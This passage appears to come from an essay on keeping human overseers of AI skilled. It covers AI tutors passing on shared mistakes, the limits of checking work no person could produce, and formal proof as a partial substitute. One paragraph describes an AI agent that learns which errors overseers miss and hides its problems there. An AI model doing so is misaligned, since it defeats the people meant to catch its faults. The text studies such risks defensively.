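A greater danger is that the tutor will teach its own mistakes. For example, a model might believe that 03/04 always means 3 April. It would then write programs that misread American dates, and tell a trainee who objected that the programs were correct. In this invented example, 30 of the 100 faults in an AI system's code come from beliefs that the tutor shares:

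| | Overseer with independent training | Overseer taught by the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Caught, of the 30 faults from shared beliefs | 24 | 0 |
| Caught, of the 70 other faults | 56 | 56 |
| Total caught | 80 | 56 |
| Score on an exam written by that model | 80% | 80% |

The exam can't reveal the difference, because the model would never include a fault that it believes to be correct code.

Using another company's model as the tutor should help, but both models may have learned the same mistake from the same text. Gan and Gan give a similar warning about a reviewer and a second model that both rely on the same incorrect reference material. At least some cases should therefore come from elsewhere, such as past failures whose causes investigators have established, or errors that independent experts have confirmed. The employer could let the tutor supply most of the practice and reserve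 for the exam a set of outside cases that the tutor has never seen.

The tutor's records need protection too, because they would show which errors each overseer tends to miss. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent that can predict what an overseer won't inspect could hide its problems there. The system under review should not have access to those records.

### Checking work that no person could produce

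Even if overseers kept every skill they have today, they would eventually have to check work that no person could have produced. They could stop the system but not take over its work. They would have to rely on the work being easier to check than to produce.

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. It takes a lot of trial and error to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 89 × 97 is right. Children can recognise a proper block pyramid before they can build one. So an overseer may be able to check an answer they couldn't have found themselves.

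The advantage is greatest when a single demonstration can show whether the AI is right. If an AI reports a security flaw in a program, an overseer can try the attack and see whether it works. But if the AI reports that the program has no flaws, no single test can confirm it. The overseer would have to search the whole program, which may be as hard as the AI's original task. Overseers usually need to confirm that nothing is wrong, as in the second case.

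Some results also take too long to appear. A doctor can't wait ten years to see whether an AI's treatment plan was right. People tend instead to judge quality by signs that are easier to see. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy, and experienced developers assumed code was correct because it had passed its tests.

The AI can divide its work into steps small enough for a person to check, or a second AI can point out the weakest step. Both methods make checking easier, but every step can be right while the whole plan rests on an unstated assumption. The second AI may also miss the same error as the first. An overseer who knows little about the subject would have trouble noticing either problem.

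People will sometimes be unable to check the AI's work well enough. Gan and Gan's model excludes errors that humans cannot evaluate, and Gaube and colleagues warn that poor oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm they are unable to prevent. An organisation would then be wrong to treat an overseer's signature as a safeguard. It could instead limit the AI to reversible actions, try the AI's plan on a small scale, or wait for independent evidence.

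Even for errors that people can detect, meeting a very high standard takes a lot of skill. In Gan and Gan's illustration, the organisation with the intermediate checker would need 6.3 times its current skill to catch 99% of deliberate attacks while the checker is down. They conclude that an organisation in this position would have to rely more on other protections, such as a second checker or a delay.

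### Could formal proof replace human checkers?

If AI has become too capable for people to review, automated checks could replace reviewers' skill altogether. Formal proof is the strongest example. A developer states exactly what a program must do, and an AI writes a proof that it always does so. A small program called a proof checker then confirms that every step follows from the rules. The proof can cover every possible input, whereas a reviewer can try only a few. The checker needs no practice, and its result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it.

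This argument is largely right where people can state a requirement exactly. Rereading code for an error that a proof has ruled out wastes an overseer's attention. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgement, and Gan and Gan say their model provides "no general justification for maximizing the human share of work".

But a proof establishes only what its statement covers. Suppose a sorting program is required only to return a list in ascending order. A program that always returned an empty list would pass, because nobody required it to return the same items it received. A proof that no patient appears in both halves of the hospital data would rule out that kind of leakage, but it would not show that the records omit patients who went to a different hospital when they fell ill again.

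Many requirements are also hard to state exactly. Nobody has formally defined what it means for a medical summary to leave out nothing important. An employer could have another AI check the summaries, but that AI's approval would not prove them correct. The second AI could be wrong without anyone noticing, and testing it would require people who could work out the right answers themselves.

Even if better training made AI systems reliable enough to need no oversight, as some people expect, someone would first have to judge whether a particular system had become that reliable, and would need the skill to check the evidence. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and that training on users' approval can reward whatever inattentive users like.

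Formal proof therefore changes which skills overseers need. They can spend less time reading code line by line, but they have to notice what a requirement leaves out. Someone who has never seen a sorting program lose items may not think to require that it keep them all. Employers who adopt formal proof could test overseers by planting omissions in the requirements instead of errors in the code.
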